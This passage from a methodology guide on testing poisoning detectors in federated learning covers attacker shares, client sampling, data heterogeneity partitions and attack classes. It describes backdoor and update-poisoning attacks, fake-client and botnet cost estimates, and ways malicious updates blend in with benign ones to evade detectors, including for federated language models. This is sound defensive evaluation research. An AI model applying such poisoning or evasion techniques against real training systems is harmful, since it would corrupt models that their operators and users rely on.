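*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways of simulating attackers' participation. With a fixed pool, the attacker controls the same clients throughout and attacks whenever the server happens to choose one. With a fixed frequency, the tester places a malicious client in every $n$th round. Federation B has a fixed pool. If a tester instead placed one malicious phone in every round, the attacker would send 1,000 updates rather than 50, although the tester might still report that the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the phones.

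How clients are selected to take part can change which attack or defence looks best. In one backdoor attack, each malicious client plants a different fragment of the trigger. Its inventors tested it with all the attackers taking part together at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues let the server choose clients at random, it succeeded on 38 per cent of trigger-carrying CIFAR-10 images, compared with 58 per cent for a plain trigger of the same size. On FEMNIST the figures were 0.2 and 65 per cent.

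Two robust aggregation rules also changed places on CIFAR-10. With random participation over 300 rounds, the plain trigger succeeded 83 per cent of the time against trimmed mean and 5 per cent against Krum. When all the attackers took part in a single round and magnified their updates, it succeeded 1 per cent of the time against trimmed mean and 76 per cent against Krum. The magnified updates were far from the benign ones but close to each other, and Krum selects an update that has near neighbours. (The magnification contributed to this reversal as well as the timing.)

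In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to tests that guarantee that attackers take part. They calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four in a round. This is a good argument against attacks that need several malicious clients at once. Their second calculation, which puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 1 in 100,000, is less convincing because that is the chance of the server drawing one particular client five times running. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients would have about a 13 per cent chance of having at least one drawn in each of five consecutive rounds.

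### The argument for very small shares

Research on untargeted attacks long assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50 per cent of clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that the practical limit in cross-device federations is about 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for update poisoning. The limit for update poisoning is lower because it requires control of the training software, while data poisoning requires only bad data on the device. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, or rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. They would also have to evade anti-malware scans and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app.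 Anyone with that much access could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware.

Their experiments with plain averaging gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Update poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Simple defences such as norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, reduced the losses at these shares to 1 percentage point or less. These results contradicted a common belief that a single malicious client could stop plain averaging from producing a usable model.

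The figures for update poisoning should be read with care, though. The paper's introduction gives the FEMNIST losses in the table, 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for update poisoning, but a later passage gives about 5 and 2 respectively. Shejwalkar and colleagues also recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker sent an enormous update, which by their own account ruins the model as soon as the server selects one malicious client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent malicious, the server selects one about once in 200 rounds, and the FEMNIST runs lasted 500. The accuracies may therefore mostly reflect how good the model became before the first malicious update arrived. The simulated federations were also small for such shares. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 clients and Purchase 5,000, so 0.01 per cent is a tenth of a client and half a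 client respectively.

A more general problem is that the cost argument limits the number of malicious devices rather than their share of the federation. At $25 per device, controlling 0.1 per cent of a billion phones would cost $25 million, but the same share of Federation B would cost only $2,500. The limits came from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of real attackers.

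Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning impractical in cross-silo federations, because the organisations are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. By that standard, testing Federation A with 20 attackers is a stress test. But even one attacker is a large share of a small federation, since one compromised hospital among ten is 10 per cent of the clients.

### The argument for large shares, and the price of fake clients

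Testers can use large shares of attackers to find the point where a detector that relies on a benign majority fails, since the server's operator can't rule such shares out. Large shares also provide plenty of malicious cases to count.

However, the share of attackers that does the most damage to the model may not be the hardest for the detector. In Federation A, 20 similar malicious updates may form a cluster that a detector can find. In Federation B, a malicious update is usually the only one in its round, and the detector has to distinguish it from a benign update from a phone with unusual data. A detector that performs well at 20 per cent may therefore miss attackers at 0.1 per cent.

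Attackers can also afford a large share of the clients if they can register fake ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app with genuine data. An attacker who wants 100 genuine clients must then buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, whereas 100 fake clients cost $100. A hybrid attacker compromises a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients.

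They compared the three attackers on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 genuine clients, 25 drawn per round, and median as the aggregation rule. In each case 20 per cent of all clients were malicious:

| Attacker | Malicious clients | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
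| Compromised clients only | 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the $500 attack did nearly as much damage as the $20,000 one. The prices are assumptions, but the ranking holds as long as fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones. Fake clients enlarge the federation, so reaching a 20 per cent share of Federation B would take 25,000 fakes on top of the 100,000 genuine phones, not 20,000.

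Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could add this many fake clients to well-protected apps such as Google's keyboard, and Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume such protection. The two papers are therefore compatible, and a realistic share of attackers depends largely on how the server checks that a new client is genuine.

### Recent practice

Researchers still do not agree on what share of clients should be attackers. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes up to 10 per cent as a production setting. Chen and colleagues recommend 1 to 10 per cent with random selection, a range they take from earlier papers on attacks. Ten per cent is a thousand times the 0.01 per cent limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for update poisoning.

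Large shares of malicious clients remain common in experiments. *FIDELIS* (2025) measured its detector's accuracy with 50, 100 and 150 clients, 25 per cent of them malicious in each case. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, drew 1 per cent of them each round, and varied the malicious share from 1 to 30 per cent. Against SignGuard, a robust aggregation rule, the paper's measure of lost accuracy rose from 22 with 5 per cent malicious clients to 73 with 20 per cent.

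For a federation like B, these choices lead to very different tests:

| Malicious share | Malicious phones | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Malicious updates in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 500 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 | 99.5% | 5,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |

Chen and colleagues also compared backdoor attacks under ideal and practical conditions, with 100 clients, 10 drawn per round and no defence. Several attacks succeeded in almost all cases under ideal conditions. Several still succeeded on images and text under practical conditions, but most were weak on Texas100, a dataset of tabular records. Adding attackers did not always make an attack stronger. Clients' data, devices and connections also varied more under the practical conditions, so this comparison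 can't isolate the effect of participation.

Khan and colleagues ran the largest experiment on the question, using posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each of the 342,477 users was a client, and the server drew 50 per round for 1,500 rounds, without any defence. The attack, Stat-Opt, pushes the model in the opposite direction to the average benign update. It did substantial damage when 20 per cent of clients, or more than 60,000 devices, were malicious. Khan and colleagues give two different thresholds below which the attack had no effect. They first write that averaging was unaffected below 5 per cent, and later that the attack's impact was zero below 2 per cent. The lower figure is safer to quote because it is consistent with both statements.

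Random participation can't fully explain this result. When 2 per cent of clients are malicious and 50 take part in each round, 64 per cent of rounds include at least one attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues found some damage with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, but they used arbitrarily large updates. The Stack Overflow server also applied updates through Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of recent changes and so limits the effect of one huge update. The experiment shows only that this attack was harmless at small shares in this system, and it involved no detector.

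### FedSGD, FedAvg and the attacker's time

The training procedure determines how many rounds the attacker has. In tests by Khan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 5 to 20 per cent as much communication as FedSGD. An earlier study had trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Stat-Opt attack reduced accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. With a carefully tuned FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced accuracy only to 96 per cent.

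In Federation A, the attacker sends 40,000 updates over 2,000 rounds and 1,000 over 50 rounds. In Federation B, 50 rounds would contain 2.5 malicious updates on average, and about one 50-round run in twelve would contain none.

Even so, FedSGD can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Khan and colleagues ran their evasive attack on FLDetector under both procedures. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the error rates were:

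| Dataset | FPR, FedSGD | FPR, FedAvg | FNR, FedSGD | FNR, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62% | 6% | 30% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Changing from FedSGD to FedAvg reduced false flags on three datasets, but FLDetector missed many more attackers on two of them. On Fashion-MNIST, it caught 70 per cent of attackers with FedSGD and none with FedAvg, so a test with FedSGD alone would have overstated how well it works with FedAvg. The tester should use the same procedure as the real system, which for most systems is FedAvg.

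### Rules for choosing and varying the settings

The number of clients, the number drawn per round and the number of rounds should match those of the system that the claim is about. Simulating a large federation takes less computation than its size suggests, because only the clients that the server draws have to train. Federation B requires 50,000 local trainings in 1,000 rounds, half as many as Federation A. Public datasets with enough clients include the Stack Overflow posts and Sentiment140, a set of tweets by 660,120 users that Dao and colleagues include in their benchmark.

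A tester who has to shrink the federation should keep the number of times each client takes part realistic. With 1,000 phones instead of 100,000 and still 50 drawn per round, each phone would take part an average of 50 times in 1,000 rounds rather than 0.5 times. A detector that uses clients' histories would then have data it would lack in Federation B.

The number of clients drawn per round also matters, even when the malicious share stays the same. If Federation B's server drew 5,000 phones rather than 50, a round would contain five malicious updates on average, and more than 99 per cent of rounds would contain at least one.

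At the start of each run, the tester should choose a whole number of malicious clients at random and let the server's normal selection decide when they take part. If the real server accepts only phones that are idle and charging, the simulation should include that rule, because an attacker can keep its devices always available. If benign phones are available 10 per cent of the time and malicious phones are always available, the 100 malicious phones in Federation B would make up about 1 per cent of the available phones, ten times their share of the population. Tests that force malicious clients to take part on a set schedule are useful for finding weaknesses, but the tester should report them separately.

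To choose the main malicious share, the tester can estimate how many devices an attacker has the resources to compromise and how many fake clients could get past registration, then divide the sum by the total number of clients, including the fake ones. Further runs should use shares above and below that figure, including zero. Reasonable values would be 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent for Federation A, and 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent for Federation B. The other settings should stay fixed while the share changes, and the detector shouldn't be given the new share unless a real server would know it.

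When attackers make up a small share of clients, a run contains few malicious updates on which to test the detector. If the detector evaluates each round separately, the tester can create more cases by saving the shared model at many points in a run without attackers. From each saved model, the tester runs the next round with one malicious client added, records the detector's output and discards the resulting model. This yields as many cases as needed, and the extra attacks don't accumulate in the model. The method measures only detection, so the tester has to measure damage to the model in ordinary runs, with attackers at their natural frequency. The tester should also report how many malicious updates reached the server in those runs and in how many rounds, since the share of attackers alone doesn't determine either number.

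## Making clients' data differ in realistic ways

How easily a detector can recognise malicious updates depends largely on how much the benign updates differ from one another. If all benign clients held similar data, their updates would lie close together and almost any fabricated update would stand out. When their data differ, the benign updates spread out, so a malicious update can lie among them, and an update from a benign client with unusual data may lie further from the centre than the malicious one. Data heterogeneity is the hardest condition for most detectors because it increases both missed attackers and false flags.

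Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that in the extreme case, if all benign clients sent the same model, an attacker could do very little. In their MNIST experiments, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the final model's error rate generally rose as the clients' data became less alike.

For clients that each compute one full gradient, as in FedSGD, the spread is easy to work out. Let $h_c$ be the average gradient over all examples of class $c$, $q_{k,c}$ the share of client $k$'s examples that belong to that class, and $p_c$ the class's share in the whole federation. If clients differ only in their mix of classes, client $k$'s gradient differs from the federation's average gradient $\bar g$ by

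$$g_k - \bar g = \sum_c (q_{k,c} - p_c)\, h_c$$

An unusual mix of classes is therefore enough to move a benign update away from the average. It can even move the update in the direction an attacker would choose, which is why FLForensics needed a second score.

### Labels, features, amounts and label quality

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) sorts heterogeneity by which part of the data distribution varies between clients. Clients can differ in their labels, as when one has an unusual mix of classes. They can also have the same mix of classes but different features, as when two hospitals see similar patients but use different scanners.

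The amount of data a client has affects its update in two ways. With batches of 50, a client with 100 examples takes two steps per pass under FedAvg and a client with 5,000 takes 100, so the larger client will usually send a longer update. The smaller client's gradients are also noisier, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A gradient from 25 examples has ten times the sampling error of one from 2,500.

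Differences in label quality are the hardest for a detector to handle, because honest mistakes can look like label swapping. Clients can also disagree about labels without any of them being wrong. For example, two hospitals may give the same patient different labels because they use different cut-offs for "high risk". Dang and colleagues call this concept shift.

Most tests cover only some of these differences. After benchmarking 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK* that existing defences mainly address differences in the labels and amount of data, and that researchers have paid too little attention to differences in features and quality. A tester can easily simulate both. To vary features, the tester can blur or recolour all the images of some clients, with one consistent change per client. To vary quality, the tester can give a few honest clients a fixed share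 of wrong labels.

### The two Dirichlet partitions

To vary the mix of labels across clients, testers commonly divide a public dataset using the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. Smaller values of its concentration parameter, $\alpha$, make the shares more uneven. Two versions of this method are in use, and readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only $\alpha$.

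The first version draws a mix of classes for each client. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. The steps are:

1. For one client, draw ten random numbers, one per class, from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$.
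2. Divide each number by the sum of all ten. The results are the client's class shares.
3. Multiply the shares by 500 and take that many images of each class from the dataset.
4. Repeat with new random numbers for every other client.

With $K$ classes, each class has an average share of $1/K$, and the standard deviation of its share across clients is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)}{K\alpha + 1}}$$

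For ten classes, this gives about 0.21 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.12 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 10$, a client typically has between 35 and 65 images of a given class. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one or two classes usually make up most of a client's data.

Under the gradient formula above, a benign gradient's typical distance from the average is proportional to this standard deviation. Lowering $\alpha$ from 10 to 0.1 spreads the benign gradients about seven times as widely. A malicious gradient that is three times as far from the average as a typical benign one at $\alpha = 10$ would be less than half as far from it as a typical benign one at $\alpha = 0.1$.

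Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's overall share before drawing, so with ten equally common classes their $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.1$ in the steps above. In this version, the number of images the clients need from a class rarely matches the number available. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 100 clients together need 5,000 images of each class on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1,060. The tester has to reuse images or fill the gaps from other classes, and should report which.

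In the second version, described in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023), the tester draws a share for each client separately for every class and divides that class's images accordingly. The clients therefore also have different amounts of data. If the tester splits CIFAR-10 among 100 clients this way, the average client has 500 images, with a standard deviation of about 220 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 470 at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, roughly one client in ten has fewer than 50 images.

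With many clients and equally common classes, both versions produce similar class mixes at the same $\alpha$. The first is better for isolating the effect of the class mix, because the tester controls separately how much data each client has. The second is closer to real federations, where the amount of data also varies between clients. But if a detector does worse at a lower $\alpha$ in the second version, the tester can't tell whether the class mix or the amount of data caused it.

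### Groups of similar clients

Fang and colleagues used a different partition, which researchers have often copied in later tests of detectors. They divided the clients into as many groups as there are classes. An example of class $l$ goes to group $l$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to one of the other groups, chosen uniformly at random. It then goes to a random client in that group. With ten classes and $p = 0.5$, half of a client's data comes from its group's class and about 5.6 per cent from each of the others. At $p = 0.1$, all clients have the same expected mix. Dou and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ for the image datasets they divided artificially, as did Jia and colleagues.

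In Federation A, this partition would produce ten groups of ten near-identical organisations. Every benign client with unusual data would have about nine others like it, so the test would be easier for a detector that looks for isolated updates than a real federation, where a hospital may be the only one of its kind. The test could be harder for a detector that splits clients into two clusters, because the benign clients already form several clusters.

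Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Under the group partition, every client had about 500 images and, except at $p = 0.9$, images from every class. Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet partition more realistic because the numbers of images and classes varied widely between clients, as in natural datasets.

It isn't always the more uneven one, though. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures unevenness by adding up the absolute differences between a client's class shares and the federation's, then averaging over clients in proportion to their data. The result is 0 if all clients have the same mix and can never exceed 2. For ten equally common classes, the expected values are:

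| Partition | Standard deviation of one class's share | Average difference from the federation's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.21 | 1.42 |
| Groups, $p = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Groups, $p = 0.9$ | 0.27 | 1.60 |
| One class per client | 0.30 | 1.80 |

A group partition with $p = 0.5$ is thus about as uneven as a Dirichlet partition with $\alpha = 0.5$, and one with $p = 0.9$ is more uneven than a Dirichlet partition with $\alpha = 0.1$. Dang and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of unevenness along with the partition method for every test. This would make results comparable between papers that use different methods or define $\alpha$ differently.

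### Natural clients

Some datasets record who produced each example, so the tester can divide the data among clients the same way. In FEMNIST, each client is one writer. The dataset has 671,585 images of 62 different characters, written by 3,400 people, or about 200 images per writer. The writers differ in their handwriting, in how much they wrote and in which characters they wrote, and the tester doesn't have to invent how these differences combine.

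A natural partition has only one level of heterogeneity, which may not suit the application. A client with two hundred handwritten characters resembles a phone more than a hospital. Testers can make larger clients by combining several writers, but combining them at random removes much of the heterogeneity. Jia and colleagues randomly grouped 927 Twitter users from Sentiment140 into 100 clients. Averaging over nine unrelated users reduces the standard deviation of most differences to about a third. They also kept only users with at least 50 tweets. The resulting clients were probably more alike than the users of a real app.

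A useful control is to shuffle a natural dataset's examples among clients at random, keeping the number each client holds, and compare the detector's results on the shuffled and original versions. The task, the model and the clients' sizes are the same in both, so any difference in the results comes from how the examples are divided among clients.

### Effects on robust aggregation

Khan and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST with trimmed mean as the aggregation rule and 20 per cent of clients malicious, and obtained these accuracies:

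| Partition | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, $p = 0.1$ | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, $p = 0.9$ | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86% | 59% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points under the most uneven Dirichlet partition and by 9 under the most uneven group partition. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy in the last row to 51 per cent. Without an attack, all four accuracies are within 5 points of one another, so clean training alone would give a tester little reason to expect such different results.

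Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater heterogeneity of the Dirichlet partition, which spreads out the benign updates and makes malicious ones harder to detect. This can't be the whole explanation if heterogeneity means the average difference in class mix, because the group partition with $p = 0.9$ is more uneven by that measure. The structure of the partition probably matters too. In the group partition, clients in the same group are nearly identical and all clients have about the same amount of data, whereas the Dirichlet partition produced some clients with very little data and noisy updates. An experiment that kept the Dirichlet class mixes but gave every client the same amount of data would help to separate these causes.

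The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues shows a similar effect for a wider range of defences. They compared clients with identical class mixes against a Dirichlet partition with $\alpha = 0.5$. The figures below are accuracies on MNIST with FedSGD, averaged over their update-poisoning attacks:

| Defence | Same class mix | Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
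| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Without attacks, the average accuracy over all the defences fell only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent, so FLAME's loss of almost 40 points can't be due to slower learning alone. FLAME's comparisons between clients become less reliable when benign clients differ. FLTrust, which uses the server's own data for comparison, lost much less, although that data came from the same distribution as the clients'. The benchmark found no clear effect of heterogeneity on how well label swapping and backdoor attacks worked.

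These figures measure the model's accuracy, not how many attackers FLAME caught or how many benign clients it excluded. Excluding benign clients can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, Fang and colleagues recorded error rates of 9 per cent with plain averaging, 17 per cent with median or trimmed mean and 29 per cent with Krum, all without an attacker.

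### Easy datasets and FLDetector's results on FEMNIST

An easy dataset can make a weak defence look good. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with FedAvg and trimmed mean, an attack that barely harmed the MNIST model caused a loss of about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. If a model learns MNIST almost as well when the average includes poisoned updates, its accuracy is no evidence that the defence removed them.

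Detection rates can also be misleading on an easy dataset. Once a model classifies nearly all of a client's examples correctly and confidently, few of them produce a large gradient. Benign updates become small and lie close together, so an invented update stands out unless it is also small. On a harder dataset, benign clients keep sending substantial updates in different directions for much longer.

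Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on both sorts of data. Since its inventors had already published results on the original datasets, they made the tasks slightly harder by adding small errors to either the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector still classified every client correctly (FPR 0, FNR 0). On FEMNIST, with 300 writers as clients, it flagged no benign clients but missed all 60 malicious ones (FPR 0, FNR 1). The outcome was the same for both kinds of error and for both FedSGD and FedAvg.

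An FPR of 0 with an FNR of 1 means that FLDetector flagged nobody. The suspicion scores of malicious and benign writers may have overlapped, as Khan and colleagues imply when they say that natural heterogeneity pushes benign updates apart and malicious ones blend in. Or the malicious writers may have had higher scores but the Gap statistic failed to recognise two groups, in which case a different cut-off would make the detector work. A tester should save every client's scores to find out which happened. Even if the scores overlapped, that wouldn't prove that the writers' different handwriting was responsible, because FEMNIST also differs from MNIST in having 62 classes instead of ten and clients of unequal size. Shuffling the images among the writers would test whether handwriting was the cause.

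Dou and colleagues obtained very different results for FLDetector on FEMNIST. They also used 300 clients and an attack from the same family, with 30 per cent of clients malicious, and reported an FPR of 3 per cent and an FNR of 9 per cent. These two rates may have been swapped, since the reported accuracy of 93 per cent fits 30 per cent malicious clients only if the FPR is 9 per cent and the FNR 3 per cent. Either way, FLDetector caught more than 90 per cent of the attackers in their test and none in Khan and colleagues'.

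Several differences between the two tests might explain the disagreement. Dou and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, had each client take one step on a batch of 64 images per round, added no errors to the data, and used the detector to exclude clients from individual rounds rather than permanently. In their test, FLDetector also did worse on two other image datasets than on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues' result still shows that perfect detection on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that FLDetector fails on naturally divided data.

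Dou and colleagues report that, in runs without attackers, FLDetector classified only 63 per cent of FEMNIST clients and 52 per cent of MNIST clients as benign. If these figures are right, it flagged more than a third of the honest clients on both datasets, even though MNIST is an easy one. The figures need independent confirmation, because the same table lists SafeFL-ML as clearing 92 per cent of honest FEMNIST clients, although its rule flags about half of all clients in every round.

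### Text and language models

To divide text among clients by class, testers use a label that describes the whole text. Next-word prediction has thousands of possible answers, and a Dirichlet draw over the whole vocabulary would not produce clients that resemble real writers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which is about training rather than detection, divides a set of mathematical questions by question type, with a per-client Dirichlet draw at $\alpha = 0.5$. Topic or language would work equally well. If the dataset records authors, as the Stack Overflow posts do, the natural partition by author is better, because people also differ in style, vocabulary and length.

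Jia and colleagues' test on Sentiment140 shows how badly a detector can do on text. The malicious clients trained on tweets with a trigger phrase, and FLDetector flagged 78 of the 80 benign clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. Heterogeneity alone doesn't explain this result, because if benign and malicious scores had overlapped, FLDetector would have flagged some of each. Instead, it separated the two groups almost perfectly but labeled the wrong one malicious. FLDetector's weakness against pure data poisoning probably contributed.

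Researchers have only begun to test detectors on large language models. *FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a defence for these models, points out that one update may contain millions or billions of parameters and that benign updates vary substantially. In the attack it considers, malicious clients replace the correct next words in their training text with wrong ones, and the variation among benign updates can hide the effect on the malicious updates.

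*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) proposes a detector for fine-tuning with LoRA, a method in which clients train small added matrices and leave the original model's parameters unchanged. Before federated training, the server trains a linear classifier on LoRA updates labelled benign or malicious. The classifier then stays fixed during federated training, where it estimates the probability that each local step of each client is malicious. The detector flags a step if this probability reaches a threshold.

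A detector trained on example updates needs a separate test for heterogeneity, because it learns what benign updates look like only from those examples. If the benign examples came from general conversation, an update from an honest client whose data is legal contracts or text in a less common language might not resemble any of them. The tester should leave some topics and languages out of the detector's training data, give them to honest clients in the simulation, and report how often the detector flags those clients.

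### Keeping malicious clients and unusual data apart

A simulation can make detection too easy by giving the malicious clients distinctive data before they attack. Suppose a tester divides MNIST among the clients of Federation A with the group partition, numbers the clients group by group, and makes clients 1 to 20 malicious. The malicious clients are then exactly the two groups with many zeros or many ones. A detector that flagged every client with many zeros or many ones would have a TPR of 100 per cent and an FPR of zero, even if it didn't respond to the attack.

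To avoid this, the tester should divide the data first and then choose the malicious clients at random, choosing again for every run. In the example, each group would then contain two attackers on average. The tester can check for any remaining link by repeating a run with the same partition and designated attackers but the attack switched off. The detector should then flag the designated clients about as often as the others. If it flags 60 per cent of the designated clients and 10 per cent of the others, their data account for part of its apparent success.

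Real attackers' data may be unusual. For example, fake clients have no genuine data, and a botnet may consist mostly of phones in one country. A tester can simulate such cases in additional runs, but should keep the results separate from the main ones because they measure the detector's combined response to the attack and the unusual data.

The FPR should also be reported separately for honest clients with rare data. Suppose four of the 80 benign organisations in Federation A are specialist hospitals, and the detector flags those four but no other benign organisations. The overall FPR of 5 per cent looks acceptable, but the rate is zero for ordinary organisations and 100 per cent for specialist hospitals. An operator who removed the flagged clients would lose all the data on rare cases, which may have been the main reason for training across many hospitals.

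False flags on honest clients with unusual data can be this concentrated in practice. Jia and colleagues plotted the first of FLForensics' two scores for one of their experiments. On that score, benign clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen label were indistinguishable from malicious ones, while other benign clients scored lower. When the method used only this score, most of the benign clients it flagged may therefore have been those with many examples of that label.

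Before running the detector, the tester should use the clients' data to decide which clients count as rare. One way to create rare clients is to draw the class proportions of most benign clients from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 10$, and those of a few from one with $\alpha = 0.1$. Another is to reserve one class, scanner type or language for a handful of clients. With four rare clients in a run, their FPR can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so the tester needs to pool many runs with different rare clients.

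### Choosing the levels for Federations A and B

Tests should cover several levels of heterogeneity, because a detector may work well up to some level and then begin to fail. FLForensics made no errors on CIFAR-10 under the group partition with $p$ at 0.1, 0.3 and the usual 0.5, but missed 15 per cent of the malicious clients at 0.7.

For Federation A, a reasonable series is $\alpha = 10$, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 per class, using the per-client version and equal amounts of data. The tester can then repeat one or two levels with unequal amounts, different image features or some wrong labels. The detector's settings should stay the same throughout, since a real server wouldn't know $\alpha$. The tester should then try at least one natural partition, such as FEMNIST with one writer per client, or medical records divided by hospital if the detector is for hospitals.

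Training settings may have to change with how unevenly the data is split among clients. Hsu and colleagues found that a wide range of learning rates worked when clients had similar data, but that very uneven data with few clients per round required careful tuning. In their most uneven settings, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1 per cent with ordinary FedAvg and 76.9 per cent with server momentum, which carries over part of the server's previous updates. Detection rates measured on a model that has barely learned anything don't apply to a properly trained one, so each level of unevenness needs its own run without malicious clients to confirm that training works.

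Federation B needs a dataset with very many natural clients, such as the Stack Overflow posts, which provide about 400 examples per user on average. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, or half an image per phone. Phones with little data differ from one another even if all their owners behave alike. If each phone holds 20 examples drawn at random from ten equally common classes, the standard deviation of one class's share is 0.07, more than twice the figure for a Dirichlet draw with $\alpha = 10$. The tester should therefore keep phones with very few examples in the simulation and also report their FPR separately.

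## Choosing the attacks

The clients' data determine how much honest updates vary, and the attack determines how a malicious update differs from them. Most detectors measure only one or two kinds of difference, such as an update's length or its direction. A detector that measures length can catch ten attacks that all send oversized updates and still miss one that sends updates of normal length. A good set of attacks can therefore be small, as long as each attack's updates are abnormal in a different way.

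Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on how the choice of attack affects results. FLPoison, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, tests 15 attacks against each of 17 defences. It runs every pairing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with FedSGD and a close relative of FedAvg, and with both similar and uneven data across clients, for a total of 2,040 settings. It measures the model's accuracy and the attack success rate, but not the TPR or FPR.

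BackFed, the backdoor benchmark by Dao and colleagues, contains 14 attacks and 17 defences. It also records which updates six detectors flagged. In its main experiments, the attacker controlled 10 per cent of clients and waited until the model was trained (2,000 clean rounds on CIFAR-10). For the next 300 rounds, malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them. Training then continued for another 300 rounds without attacks.

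### Six classes of attack

The simplest attack involves no training. The malicious client fills its update with random numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Like privacy noise, this update is almost at right angles to every honest update. In a network with 1.66 million parameters, the cosine between them is usually within 0.001 of zero. Detectors that compare distances between clients or use reference data should detect the update if $\sigma$ is large. But the cosine is slightly positive about half the time, so FLTrust would give only about half of these updates a trust score of exactly zero. The rest would get a negligible weight and do no harm, but a tester who counts only zeros as flags would record a TPR of about 50 per cent.

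In sign flipping, the client trains honestly and then reverses the result:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda \Delta$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the update is as long as an honest one, and only its direction is abnormal. How abnormal the direction is depends on the clients' data. If two honest updates of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, they are 1.18 apart, and flipping one increases the distance to 1.61. If very uneven data lowers the similarity to 0.05, the distances are 1.38 and 1.45, which a detector could hardly tell apart.

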